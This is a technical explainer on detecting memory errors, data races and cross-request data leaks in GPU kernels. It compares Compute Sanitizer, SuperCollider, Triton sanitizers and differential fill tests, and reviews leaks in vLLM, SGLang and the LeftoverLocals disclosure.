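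Small differences in how a test is built can reverse the result. In the cuCatch suite, Compute Sanitizer caught every overrun from one global buffer into the next. In GMSBench, it missed them when the buffers came from *cudaMalloc*. This is probably because GMSBench keeps allocating memory until two buffers have the required positions, while the cuCatch tests probably left a gap between buffers. The result for a real kernel also depends on where its tensors happen to be in memory.

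Constructed tests can also overstate how well memcheck works, because each one is written to trigger its fault, while real bugs often appear only with particular inputs. Ghosh and colleagues built SCuBA, which analyses source code to determine whether any input could cause an out-of-bounds access. In 20 programs, it found 45 such bugs that Compute Sanitizer had missed, 30 of them previously unreported. This is not a miss rate either, because the researchers were looking specifically for bugs that tools like memcheck overlook.

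One example is a fluid simulation whose kernel always runs 256 threads per block. Each thread reads one element of an array whose size depends on two numbers supplied by the user. If both are 1, the array has 24 elements and the other 232 threads read past its end. With larger inputs, the array has more than 256 elements and this read stays in bounds.

AI-written kernels have the same kind of bug. One layer normalisation kernel that Chatterjee and colleagues examined writes outside its shared memory when the batch size reaches 257. Sizes just above a power of two, single-element tensors and views that start partway through a larger tensor are more likely to expose such faults than the benchmark's own sizes, provided the task requires the kernel to support those inputs.

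### CuSafe and sanitizers for Triton

*CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a sanitizer for ordinary NVIDIA GPUs that combines tags in pointers with bounds stored alongside the buffers. It also randomises memory addresses to reduce confusion between a freed buffer and its replacement. On 33 test programs, it had the best coverage of both out-of-bounds and lifetime faults among the GPU sanitizers compared. The project page gives its accuracy as 100% and describes it as the first open-source sanitizer for NVIDIA GPUs. However, the 33 programs are constructed tests, and GMSBench's designers consider them too few and too narrow to cover GPU memory errors in general. If CuSafe takes its bounds from CUDA allocations, as memcheck does, PyTorch's caching would also prevent it from detecting overruns between tensors.

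A sanitizer for Triton kernels can work with the original code instead of GPU instructions. *Triton-San* (Yu, Lu et al., 2025) translates the kernel into a CPU program and runs it with AddressSanitizer, a widely used memory checker for C and C++. In one of the paper's examples, the output has three elements and each block processes two. The second block covers positions 2 and 3, counting from 0, so its mask should switch off position 3, which doesn't exist. The programmer set the mask to true everywhere, so the kernel writes past the end of the output.

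Triton-San found every bug that its developers had planted in a set of minimal kernels, with no false positives. The tensors are in CPU memory, so PyTorch's GPU allocator can't hide an overrun. But AddressSanitizer also relies on forbidden zones around buffers, so it can miss an access that lands beyond them. Triton-San tests a translation of the kernel, so it can't find errors introduced when Triton compiles the code for the GPU.

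*Triton-Sanitizer* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead turns the kernel's addresses and masks into formulas and has a solver check whether any access can leave its tensor. If an address depends on data the kernel reads from memory, such as a list of indices, the tool simulates the access. The researchers ran it on seven widely used collections of Triton kernels and found 24 previously unknown memory errors, eight of which they have fixed. Unlike the errors in constructed tests, these were in code that people already use. The number of errors the tool missed is unknown, so this result doesn't give a detection rate.

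## Racecheck: detecting unsynchronised access

Racecheck, another Compute Sanitizer tool, reports data races in shared memory. A data race occurs when two threads access the same location without synchronisation and at least one of them writes to it. If one thread reads the location before the other has written to it, the reader gets stale data, even though the kernel eventually writes to the location. The order of the accesses can change from run to run, so the output may be right most of the time.

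Sentinel values and initcheck can expose such a read only on runs where it happens too early. Racecheck analyses complete traces of a kernel's memory accesses, according to *SuperCollider* (Stephenson, Damani and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA paper about a different race detector. It can therefore report two accesses that no synchronisation separates, even if the threads ran in the right order and the result was correct.

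### Three hazards and a missing barrier

NVIDIA calls a conflicting pair of accesses a hazard and distinguishes three types:

- In a read-after-write hazard, a thread should read a value that another thread writes, but it may read too early and get the old contents.
- In a write-after-read hazard, a thread should read a value before another thread overwrites it, but the write may come first.
- In a write-after-write hazard, two threads write to the same location, and the final value depends on which of them writes last.

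NVIDIA's manual demonstrates the first type with a kernel that adds up 128 integers in a single thread block. Each thread writes one 4-byte integer to shared memory, and thread 0 then reads and adds them all. The kernel is missing a barrier between these two steps. In CUDA, a barrier is a call to `__syncthreads()`, which makes every thread in the block wait until all the others have reached the same point. Without it, thread 0 may read an integer before another thread has written it.

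Racecheck reports one race, between the line that writes and the line that reads, and counts 508 hazards in it. It counts each byte separately. Thread 0 reads 128 integers but wrote one of them itself, which leaves 127 that it could read too early:

127 threads × 4 bytes = 508 hazards.

Adding the barrier fixes the bug, but barriers can also be misused. Compute Sanitizer's synccheck tool reports errors such as a `__syncthreads()` call that only some of a block's threads reach.

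If thread 0 reads too early, it gets whatever earlier work left in shared memory. When an evaluator runs the kernel several times on the same inputs, that leftover value could be the correct number from the previous run, and the sum would then be right despite the race.

Racecheck lets the kernel finish after it finds a hazard, so an evaluator again has to set `--error-exitcode` to notice the report. By default the tool processes at most 10 million hazards. With the bug above, a grid of 20,000 blocks would produce 10.16 million, so a second race elsewhere in the kernel might go unreported. An environment variable raises the limit, and since version 2026.3 an option can restrict the check to selected blocks.

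### Races within a warp

A GPU runs threads in groups of 32 called warps. On NVIDIA GPUs older than the Volta generation, the threads of a warp ran in lockstep, and programmers often relied on this instead of using a barrier. Volta and later GPUs do not guarantee lockstep execution.

In NVIDIA's second example, one thread in each warp adds up the numbers that its warp wrote. The kernel has a barrier before it combines the warps' sums, but none within each warp. Racecheck reports that thread 32 may read a location before thread 35 has written to it. Calling `__syncwarp()`, a barrier for a single warp, prevents this. Racecheck classes such a hazard as a warning, not an error, because the programmer may have intended it. An evaluator should reject kernels for these warnings too, since NVIDIA tells developers to fix such code for current GPUs.

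*LARK* gives an example of a write-after-read hazard in a matrix multiplication kernel written by a language model. Each block is a single warp, which copies a slab of each matrix into shared memory, multiplies the slabs, and then copies the next ones over them. Without the barrier at the end of the loop, a thread may overwrite a slab that another thread is still reading. The kernel can still pass every test, because on a given GPU the warp may always finish reading before any thread writes. LARK detects the missing barrier, one line in about 300, because the kernel fails a proof that no two threads conflict, and the failed proof identifies two threads that access the same shared memory cell.

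### The duplicate cache position

Racecheck covers only shared memory. According to NVIDIA's release notes, no version up to 2026.3 has added support for races in global memory.

Chatterjee and colleagues found such a race in an AI-optimised kernel that computes gradients for a cache. For each position in a sequence, the kernel looks up the number of a cache entry in a list. It copies the gradient stored in that entry to the output and then sets the entry to zero. In their example, the sequence has two positions, each handled by a different block, and the list is [0, 0]. Both blocks therefore use entry 0. If the entry holds the gradient g, the reference returns g for both positions, but the kernel's result depends on timing:

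| Order of events | Output for position 0 | Output for position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both blocks read the entry before either clears it | g | g |
| Block 0 reads and clears it before block 1 reads | g | 0 |
| Block 1 reads and clears it before block 0 reads | 0 | g |

Memcheck misses this bug because every access is aligned and in bounds. Initcheck misses it because the entry contains valid data before the launch and the kernel itself writes the zeros, so there is no uninitialised read to report. For the same reason, changing the leftover contents of memory has no effect. A comparison with the reference can expose the bug, but only if the test's list contains a duplicate and one block clears the entry before the other reads it.

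Chatterjee and colleagues found the race without running the kernel. Their system inserted an assertion that the two blocks use different offsets in the cache, and the verifier rejected it because both offsets can be zero. Because the race is between blocks, clearing the entries in a second launch would fix it, but a barrier inside each block would not.

### Results on three test suites

*Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* includes five race tests. In each one, threads increment the same counter without synchronisation. Two threads might both read 5 and both write 6, which loses an update. Racecheck caught both races in shared memory and missed all three in global memory, with the same results on three GPUs. Its score of 40% mostly reflects how many tests the benchmark has for each type of memory.

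Stephenson and colleagues report a lower detection rate on Indigo, a suite of small graph-processing kernels in which most races are in global memory. Racecheck found 40 of 266 races (15%). iGUARD, a research tool that also tracks accesses to global memory, found 97% when the input graphs were not tiny, but it raised many false alarms on race-free kernels.

The same researchers created cuHadron, a suite of 27 tests for newer CUDA features and less familiar kinds of race. It contains 23 races and four race-free controls. In November 2026 Chatterjee and colleagues published these results for it, taking iGUARD's from the earlier paper:

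| Test category | Tests | Compute Sanitizer | iGUARD | SuperCollider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads of one warp on different branches | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Background copies between global and shared memory | 9 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Blocks that access one another's shared memory | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Blocks that do not normally run at the same time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kernels on different streams | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
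| Kernels and copies started by the CPU | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two GPUs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| CPU and GPU | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All races | 23 | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| False alarms on race-free controls | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the controls, threads access different bytes of the same 4-byte word, which is not a race. iGUARD flagged two of the controls as races because it tracks whole words by default. The false alarms disappeared when Stephenson and colleagues made iGUARD track single bytes.

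One of Compute Sanitizer's nine detections is surprising because the test is meant to contain a race in global memory, where a background copy reads while other threads write. Racecheck may have reported it because the copy's destination is in shared memory.

SuperCollider's developers designed the cuHadron suite and deliberately chose features that other race detectors rarely support, so the ranking favours SuperCollider. iGUARD's score of 1 out of 23 is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles ordinary kernels. Chatterjee and colleagues' own verifier found all 14 races that occur within a single kernel launch, but none of the nine that involve another kernel, the CPU or a second GPU.

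### SuperCollider

SuperCollider does not keep a record of which threads accessed which locations. Instead, the compiler adds a few instructions around each ordinary memory access:

1. The thread reads a location, as in the original program.
2. It pauses for a random time, during which other threads can run.
3. It reads the same location again.
4. If the two values differ, another thread has changed the location, and SuperCollider reports a race.

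After a thread writes to memory, SuperCollider makes it pause and check that the value it wrote is still there. It also reports threads in the same warp that write to the same address. It skips atomic operations and other accesses meant for synchronisation. Under CUDA's memory rules, a location used by an ordinary access must not change before the next synchronisation, so any change proves a race and the tool has no false positives.

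In the duplicate-position kernel, block 1 might read g, pause, and then read zero because block 0 has cleared the entry. SuperCollider should then report the race, even though block 1's first read returned the correct value. If block 0 clears the entry before block 1's first read, both reads return zero and SuperCollider reports nothing, but the output is wrong and a comparison with the reference can catch it.

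Large launches have more blocks than the GPU can hold at once, so an early block and a late one may never run at the same time. SuperCollider can change the order by replacing each block's index i with

(a × i + b) mod N,

where N is the number of blocks and a has no common factor with N, so that every index still appears exactly once. This exposed the race between distant blocks in cuHadron. It found no additional races in real programs, but some tests of CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication, hung because they depended on the order of the blocks.

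SuperCollider misses a race if the conflicting threads write the same value, or if the value at a location changes and then changes back between the two reads. It also requires recompiling the program with a modified compiler. It usually identifies only one of the threads involved, whereas racecheck gives the source lines of both accesses.

On 59 programs that all three tools could finish, SuperCollider slowed execution by a factor of 5.9 on average (geometric mean), compared with 159 for iGUARD and 178 for racecheck. Racecheck's largest slowdown was a factor of 70,433, and another 67 programs timed out under it.

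Stephenson and colleagues found more than 90 races in libraries and benchmarks, including one in NVIDIA's own CUDA Programming Guide. Some of these races cause no trouble now, but CUDA treats every data race as undefined behaviour. Compilers may therefore assume that races never happen, and a later compiler could break a kernel that works today. An evaluator has good reason to reject a kernel with a race even if its output is always right.

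### Races between streams

Two correct kernels can also race if they run on different streams, because their work can overlap. PyTorch's *CUDA Stream Sanitizer* (2022) documents a tool that records which streams access each tensor and checks whether the program has synchronised them. In its example, one kernel fills a tensor with random numbers on the default stream, and a second multiplies the tensor by 5 on a new stream. If the second kernel starts before the first has finished, it may read uninitialised data, or the first may overwrite part of the second's result.

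Setting the environment variable `TORCH_CUDA_SANITIZER` to 1 turns the tool on. When it detects a possible race, it prints the two operations involved and the code that called them, then ends the program. Making the new stream wait for the default one fixes the race.

The tool is still a prototype. It analyses CUDA calls made by PyTorch's own functions, so it probably misses a kernel that a candidate's compiled extension launches directly on another stream. It also does not check for races between the threads of a single kernel.

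### Why repeated runs find races only by chance

Running a kernel repeatedly and comparing the outputs bit by bit covers global as well as shared memory, but it detects a race only if the race changes the output during one of the runs. Let p be the probability that this happens in a given run. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all miss the race is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A race that changes the output in 1% of runs has a 0.99⁵, or about 95%, chance of going undetected in five test runs. The chance is still 37% with 100 runs and only falls below 5% with 299. A service that launches the same kernel a million times a day would return about 10,000 wrong results daily.

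Many races are much easier to trigger, at least with SuperCollider's random delays. Stephenson and colleagues ran four collections of programs five times each. With pauses of up to 5 microseconds after each read, 65 of the 79 races they found appeared in all five runs. These figures exclude any race that never appeared. In HeCBench, one of the collections, three races appeared in only one run, which suggests that p is about 0.2. Five runs would miss such a race about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the programs probably contain others like them. Longer pauses help, raising the number of races found in HeCBench from 35 with the shortest setting to 48 with the longer one.

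The formula is also too optimistic when runs are not independent. An evaluator usually repeats a kernel on the same GPU with the same inputs, so the threads may run in nearly the same order each time. Suppose a race changes the output in 2% of runs on one GPU model and never on another. The chance of missing it in 299 runs on the first model is only 0.2%. If the evaluator tests only on the second model, no number of runs will find the race, and the kernel will fail only after someone moves it to the first.

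## Data leaking from one request to another

A model server keeps a language model loaded on a GPU and answers requests from many users. A memory fault in one of its kernels can cause cross-request leakage, in which data from one user's request affects or appears in another user's answer.

Leakage is possible because requests share memory. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source servers, combine requests into batches, so one kernel launch processes a tensor in which several users' tokens sit side by side. They also keep a KV cache, which holds a key vector and a value vector for every token the model has processed, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Such servers divide the cache into fixed-size blocks, as AWS Neuron's *Padding and Batching with Block KV* explains, and requests that begin with the same text can share blocks. When a request ends, its blocks return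 to a pool for later requests. Some kernels also need scratch buffers that outlive any single request. For example, vLLM reserves 256 MiB for FlashInfer, a library of attention kernels.

### Four routes for a leak

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a fault in vLLM's support for GGUF, a file format for compressed models. vLLM expands the compressed weights into a tensor that it allocates with `torch::empty`, which doesn't clear the memory. It calculates the number of elements in 64 bits but passes it to the kernel's launch code as a 32-bit integer, which keeps only the lowest 32 bits. The advisory's example is a matrix of 65,536 by 65,536, which has 2³² elements, so the count becomes 0 and the kernel writes nothing. With one more row, the count would be 65,536, enough to fill only the first row. Any part of the tensor that the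 kernel doesn't write keeps its old contents, possibly another user's data, and the model uses them as weights. An attacker could publish a model file with such dimensions and wait for someone to load it. The fault affected vLLM versions 0.5.5 to 0.23.0.

A recycled cache block still holds the previous request's keys and values until the new request overwrites them. A server can also recycle memory too early. SGLang had a race condition that caused this in a mode that processes the results of one step while the GPU runs the next. When a request finished, the server could give its slot in a lookup table to a new request while the running step was still reading that slot. A fix from February 2026 keeps the slot out of use until that step has finished.

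One AI-written kernel reads seven numbers past the end of a one-element view. The view holds a bias, which the kernel adds to its input before applying GELU, a common activation function. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that the seven unrelated values can therefore enter the computation. Their verifier catches the fault by requiring that 8 × i + 7, the position of the last number in load i, be less than the length of the view. For the first load (i = 0) this means 7 < 1, which is false. In a server, the over-read leaks user data only if the neighbouring values come from another request. If they are other weights, the answer may be wrong, but no user data leaks.

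vLLM had a fault that did reach other users' data. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, an integer overflow in an activation kernel could give one user part or all of another's result from the same batch. The kernel multiplies a token's position in the batch by 2d, the length of each token's row, to find where the row starts. dparikh79, in *Fix integer overflow in libtorch_stable/activation_kernels.cu pointer arithmetic*, notes that this multiplication uses 32 bits. If d is 16,384, the row for token 131,072 should start at element 2³², but the product wraps around to 0 and the kernel reads the first token's row. A test with a few short requests never gets that far. vLLM fixed the fault in version 0.27.0.

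Some kernels keep state between calls. FlashInfer requires the caller to zero one of its scratch buffers before first use, and again whenever the batch size changes, because the change can move the sections inside the buffer. If the server doesn't do this, the kernel may treat data left over from an earlier batch as its own records.

Leftover state can also lead a kernel to read another request's live data. vLLM keeps a table in which each row lists the cache blocks of one active request. When a short request takes over the row of a longer one, the old block numbers remain at the end of the row. In the April 2026 proposal *Zero block_table row tail to fix concurrent variable-length prefill non-determinism*, parasol-aser argues that FlashInfer can read too far along the row and follow an old number into the cache of a request that is still running. This would explain a bug report in which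 the same prompts produced up to seven different answers in 20 runs. But the proposal shows only that such a read could happen, and it gives an expected result for the main test, not a measured one.

### What each check can see

The table shows how the checks apply to each route. The two-request test sends request B once after each of two versions of an earlier request A, then compares B's answers. The part after next describes this test in detail.

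| Route | Initcheck | Memcheck | Filling memory with NaN | Two-request test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh memory never cleared | Reports it if PyTorch's caching is off | Misses it | Exposes it if the fill covers the memory that the kernel receives | Exposes it if A's data is in that memory |
| Recycled cache block | Misses it | Misses it | Exposes it if the tester fills blocks between requests | Exposes it if B receives A's blocks |
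| Read into a neighbour's data | Misses it | Reports only reads outside every allocation | Exposes it if the neighbouring memory holds the fill | Exposes it if A is the neighbour |
| State kept between calls | Misses it | Misses it | May break a correct kernel | Exposes it if A changes the state |

Initcheck detects only the fresh-memory route, because in the other three cases another request or an earlier call properly wrote the data. Memcheck reports little because each address belongs to a live allocation. In the activation kernel, even checking accesses against the input tensor's bounds would not catch the leak, since both users' rows are in the same tensor.

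Filling a buffer like FlashInfer's with NaN can make a correct kernel fail, because the kernel may rely on the zeros in it. The tester can instead run request B after request A and compare the answer to B with the one from a freshly started server.

### A cache block with three spare slots

Suppose that a cache block has 16 slots and the current request has filled 13 of them. The last three still hold values from an earlier request. For each new token, attention computes a weighted sum of the value vectors v₁ to v₁₆:

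output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₆v₁₆.

Kernels often process the whole block because a fixed size is faster, and they use a mask to set w₁₄, w₁₅ and w₁₆ to zero. If a number in v₁₄ is 5.2, it contributes 0 × 5.2 = 0, and the same holds for any other finite number. The earlier request therefore has no effect on the output, and the two-request test passes. But 0 × NaN is NaN, so a single NaN in the spare slots makes the output NaN. An evaluator that fills free cache blocks with NaN will therefore reject this kernel.

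That is a false alarm if the spare slots can hold only finite values, because then no information passes from the old request to the new one and the kernel is safe. A server can guarantee finite values by clearing each block before handing it out. Without that guarantee, the kernel relies on every earlier request having left only finite values.

That assumption failed in vLLM. Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 combine attention layers with Mamba layers, which summarise the text so far in a running state, and vLLM let both types draw on the same pool of cache blocks. *Zero freed SSM cache blocks on GPU* (vadiklyutiy, 2026) explains that Mamba layers store 32-bit numbers, while attention layers read the same memory as 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Ordinary 32-bit data can then be read as NaN or infinity, and multiplying infinity by zero also gives NaN. In the 16-bit format FP16, one bit pattern in 32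 is NaN or infinite. The lower half of a 32-bit number holds its least significant digits, which are close to random, so a recycled block with thousands of these numbers almost certainly contains some of those patterns. The NaNs spread to other requests that shared the same cache blocks, and the model's accuracy declined over time.

During the review, vadiklyutiy argued that masking by multiplication is incorrect in general and that the kernels should be fixed. Ordinary attention can also produce a NaN in rare cases. Garbage in one user's answer may be tolerable, but a kernel that passes the NaN on can spoil other users' answers. The fix that vLLM merged in March 2026 clears the blocks instead of changing the kernels. An early version cleared each block when it was released, but this erased data that later requests with the same opening text could have reused, so the final version clears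 blocks when they are allocated. Clearing took about 1% of the time of a step that processes new prompts and 0.1% of the time of a step that generates tokens. The fix applies only to attention blocks in hybrid models.

The alarm therefore shows a real fragility, but it doesn't prove that one user can read another's data. To check for a leak, an evaluator can repeat the run with large finite values in the spare slots. If the output changes, old data is entering the computation. If only NaN changes the output, the kernel should either discard masked values outright or run only on servers that clear their blocks.

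A NaN alarm can also mislead engineers about the cause of a failure. In March 2026, developers were investigating occasional NaNs from DeepSeek-R1. vLLM pads batches with dummy requests to keep the batch size fixed, and the attention kernels write no output for them, so their rows in the output buffer keep old values. elvircrn (2026) argued in *Zero-init MLA attention output buffers to prevent NaN from CUDA graph padding* that old NaNs in those rows reached real requests when the server converted the batch to 8-bit numbers, because the conversion scales every number by the largest absolute value in the batch. The proposed fix was to set the buffers to zero first. A colleague tested it with one real request, 127 dummies and buffers full of NaN. The largest value was NaN in all three configurations without the fix, and an ordinary number with it.

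A finite leftover value could cause a subtler error here. If the real values are all below 0.5 and a dummy row contains 100, the scale grows at least 200-fold, and the smallest real values may round to zero.

The fix also reserved a separate buffer for each of the model's 61 layers, about 15 GiB in total, and one user's server ran out of memory. Later in March, elvircrn wrote a commit to undo the fix, attributing the original NaNs to a different bug in code that simulates how the model assigns tokens to experts. The test had correctly shown that the kernels skip the dummy rows, but not that the skipped rows had caused the failures in production.

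### The two-request test

The two-request test applies a differential run to a whole server. Request A takes the place of the fill pattern:

1. The tester starts the server with a small pool of cache blocks, so that B has to reuse A's. The server picks the most likely token at every step instead of sampling, and the sharing of blocks between requests is off.
2. The tester sends A, waits for the answer, and then sends B and records the answer.
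3. After restarting the server, the tester sends A′, which has the same length as A but different content, and then B again.
4. B's two answers must match.

A test for reads into a neighbour's data has to run A and B in the same batch. A and A′ should also produce the same number of tokens, so that the server allocates memory in the same order and groups the requests the same way. A third run with A followed by B shows whether B's answer varies even when the earlier request stays the same.

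VulDB's disputed vulnerability report, *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, claims that vLLM reuses cache blocks without clearing them, so one user's conversation can influence another's answer or even appear in it word for word. It reports the same result in 10 out of 10 runs. AjAnubolu (2026), in *Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttention models*, proposed clearing the blocks for ordinary attention models too, and adding a regression test.

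But the vulnerability's database entry, GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), marks it as disputed and notes that the proposed patch did not fix the problem. The entry quotes a third party's explanation that the answers may differ for a harmless reason. vLLM groups requests by arrival time, and it can call a different kernel for a different group size, which changes the rounding. Setting vLLM's `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT` variable to 1 is meant to remove this variation. For the leftover block numbers, parasol-aser reports that the answers still varied with the setting on, so harmless rounding is a less likely explanation there. That proposal also includes an automatic test that runs prompts of different lengths together 20 times and requires identical answers.

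Comparing only the text of B's answers can miss a leak. At each step the model gives every possible token a score, and the server picks the highest. If the best two tokens score 12.0 and 11.5, a leak must shift the gap by more than 0.5 to change the choice. A leak that shifts the scores by 0.01 leaves most answers unchanged. The tester should therefore compare the scores bit by bit, which works only if the server's results are otherwise repeatable.

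Even large amounts of foreign data may have little visible effect. *KV Cache is More Robust Than You Think in Large Language Models* describes experiments, prompted by a bug in SGLang, that corrupted the caches of two Qwen2.5 models. Replacing 2% of the cache with random noise made accuracy collapse, but accuracy held up much better with zeros or with content from elsewhere, even when that content replaced 30% of the larger model's cache. Data left over from another user's request is more like that content than like random noise.

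Accuracy tests are therefore a weak defence against leaks. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts AI-written kernels into PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang, and tests each one with the project's unit tests, a model accuracy check and a speed measurement. The accuracy check does catch other faults, since on average only 47.65% of the kernels that passed every unit test also preserved the model's accuracy. But a kernel that mixes in a little of another user's data could pass all three tests.

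The test also misses faults that its requests don't trigger, such as the overflow at token 131,072. Compute Sanitizer's published detection rates come from small standalone programs, not servers with several users, so they don't indicate how well it detects leaks.

### Planting a marker

A test can also plant a distinctive marker in A's data and search for it after B has run. If the marker is a random string in A's prompt, it should never appear in B's answer. This checks the whole server, including any caches outside the GPU, so a match doesn't show that a kernel caused the leak. A user reported this symptom in the Gemini API in a post on Google's developer forum, *generateContent with responseSchema returns content from a different, unrelated prior request*, but could not tell whether caching or something else caused it.

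A more direct test is to write a chosen bit pattern into A's cache blocks or tensors and search B's output and scratch memory for it. The pattern has to be long enough that it is unlikely to appear by chance. A 256 MiB buffer holds about 134 million 16-bit numbers, so a one-number pattern would appear about 2,000 times if the contents were random. A pattern of four consecutive numbers would almost never appear by chance.

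Finding the marker in scratch memory doesn't prove that B's kernels read it, because A may have left it there. If the tester overwrites the scratch memory after A finishes, any marker found later must be a copy made during B's run. This doesn't work for buffers that carry state between calls, because overwriting them removes the state under test.

A marker reveals direct copies of A's data, but the pattern disappears if a kernel adds A's number to another or rounds it to 8 bits, even though A's data still affects the answer. NaN survives most arithmetic, so it detects this influence better, but it also causes alarms in kernels that are safe with finite data, as in the example with three spare slots.

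### LeftoverLocals and the vendors' fixes

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that many GPUs leaked data between separate programs through the scratchpad, which CUDA calls shared memory and other systems call local memory. A writer program filled the scratchpad with a marker, the number 123. A listener program then copied the scratchpad to global memory, without initialising it first, and searched for 123. The researchers tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD.

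They then replaced the writer with llama.cpp, a program for running language models, and a model with 7 billion parameters. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the listener could read about 5.5 MB per kernel launch, or 181 MB per query. The weights of the model's last layer were too large to steal, but they were public. The layer's input was only 4 KB and fitted entirely in the scratchpad. From the public weights and the stolen input, the attacker could calculate each token and reconstruct most of the model's answer to the user.

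For the demonstration, the researchers replaced llama.cpp's matrix-vector kernel with a more conventional one that keeps the whole input in the scratchpad. An optimisation can therefore change how much data a kernel leaves behind for others to read, even if the kernel's output is correct.

Clearing the scratchpad after each kernel isn't always enough. Mesa, an open-source graphics driver, already did this on AMD GPUs, but it used a separate kernel to do the clearing, so the listener could run between the two and read the data before Mesa erased it.

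Vendors have since released fixes. By February 2024, Apple had confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 chips, Qualcomm had patched some devices, and Imagination had updated its driver after Google found the leak on some Imagination GPUs. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, AMD began releasing fixes in May 2024. They add a mode, off by default, that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. AMD expects the mode to reduce performance. Another part of AMD's defences is a small GPU program that clears the scratchpad and registers between workloads. In *drm/amdgpu/gfx10*, Shanmugam (2025) extended this program to an older family of GPUs.

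Related faults have continued to appear. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* describes a Linux driver fault that let one process read what another had left in global memory. Version 6.10 of the Linux kernel fixed it. AMD (2026) disclosed in May that its GPU firmware did not properly clean up some shared registers.

Clearing memory between processes does little to prevent leaks between requests on a model server, because the same process usually handles all users' requests. The driver treats this as a single program reusing its own memory, so the server and its kernels must keep the requests apart.

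## What the checks cost and when to run them

A search for a fast kernel can produce thousands of candidates, so an evaluator can check them all only if the check is quick. Filling memory takes microseconds or milliseconds. Running a kernel under a sanitizer takes seconds or minutes, and proving it safe usually takes longer.

### Fills and repeated runs

A fill does no arithmetic, so its cost is roughly the time the GPU needs to write the data:

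fill time = bytes / memory bandwidth.

NVIDIA's H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory and a maximum bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second. An output of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format, takes up 33.6 MB, so filling it at that rate takes about 10 microseconds. Filling all 80 GB takes about 24 milliseconds. Real fills take longer because they rarely reach the maximum bandwidth and launching each one adds a few microseconds.

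A differential run needs a second fill and a second launch, so it roughly doubles the execution time. With a control run over the first pattern, the time triples instead. For a kernel that takes 1 millisecond, two runs with all memory filled take about 50 milliseconds, including 48 for the fills. Copying the output to the CPU adds about 0.7 milliseconds if the connection carries 50 GB per second. These times are small compared with compiling a CUDA kernel, which often takes tens of seconds.

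Fills have to stay outside the timed part of a run because a fast kernel can take as little time as the fill. For example, a kernel that reads a 33.6 MB input and writes an output of the same size has to move 67 MB, which takes at least 20 microseconds. If the reference takes 40 microseconds, a candidate that reaches this limit has a speedup of 2. Including a 10-microsecond fill in both timings lowers the measured speedup to 50/30, or 1.67.

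A fill can affect the timing even if it finishes before the clock starts. The H100's L2 cache holds 50 MB, so a fill of 33.6 MB can push much of the input out of the cache and leave the output buffer in it. The kernel then reads its input more slowly and may write its output faster. The evaluator can avoid this by clearing the cache after the fill. *SOL-ExecBench* clears the cache by overwriting a 256 MB buffer, which takes about 80 microseconds. The CPU launches GPU work without waiting for it to finish, so an evaluator that measures time on the CPU also has to wait for the GPU before starting the clock.

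The timed runs don't need poisoned memory. Filling 80 GB before each of 100 runs would add 2.4 seconds per candidate. Refilling only the output buffer once after the timing, then checking one more run, is faster.

### How much sanitizers slow a program

NVIDIA's manual says only that programs run much slower under Compute Sanitizer. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) measured the slowdown for three of its tools on 14 CUDA programs, with 100 inputs each. For inputs that launched a kernel, memcheck reduced the number of runs per second by 39%, racecheck by 66% and initcheck by 32%. On average, a run therefore took about 1.6, 2.9 and 1.5 times as long, respectively.

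These figures cover whole programs, including the time to start a process and set up CUDA. When the researchers included inputs that the CPU code rejected before launching any kernel, the losses rose to 71% for memcheck and 82% for racecheck. Those runs are quick without a tool, but Compute Sanitizer takes about the same time to load whether or not there is a kernel to check.

Measurements that focus on GPU work show much larger slowdowns. The 2023 paper on cuCatch, NVIDIA's research tool for memory errors, reports that the tool ran 63 times faster than memcheck on average. Since cuCatch slowed programs by 19%, this suggests that memcheck slowed them roughly 75-fold. Many of those timings covered only the kernel and excluded the time taken to launch it.

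The slowdown also depends on what the kernel does. Racecheck's average slowdown of 178× came from 59 HeCBench programs. On the Indigo suite, Stephenson and colleagues measured average slowdowns of only 2.1× for small graphs and 4.1× for large ones, with a worst case of 1,922×. The Indigo averages are probably low because racecheck ignores races in global memory.

A simple model for a sanitized run is therefore

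total time = start-up time under the tool + slowdown × normal GPU time.

Most of the added time comes from start-up when an evaluator launches a short kernel once, and from the slowdown when the kernel is long or the evaluator launches it hundreds of times.

The table compares published averages. The rows come from different programs and GPUs, so they don't rank the tools.

| Tool | Workload | Running time relative to normal | Source |
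|---|---|---|---|
| Initcheck | 14 programs, including start-up | 1.5 | Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis |
| Memcheck | 14 programs, including start-up | 1.6 | Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis |
| Racecheck | 14 programs, including start-up | 2.9 | Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis |
| Racecheck | 59 HeCBench programs | 178 | Stephenson and colleagues |
| SuperCollider | 130 HeCBench programs | 4.9 to 11.2, depending on the length of the pauses | Stephenson and colleagues |
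| cuCatch | 28 kernels on a simulated GPU | 1.36 | Ibn Ziad and colleagues |
| CuSafe | 44 programs, including two Llama models | 1.13 | Lu and colleagues |

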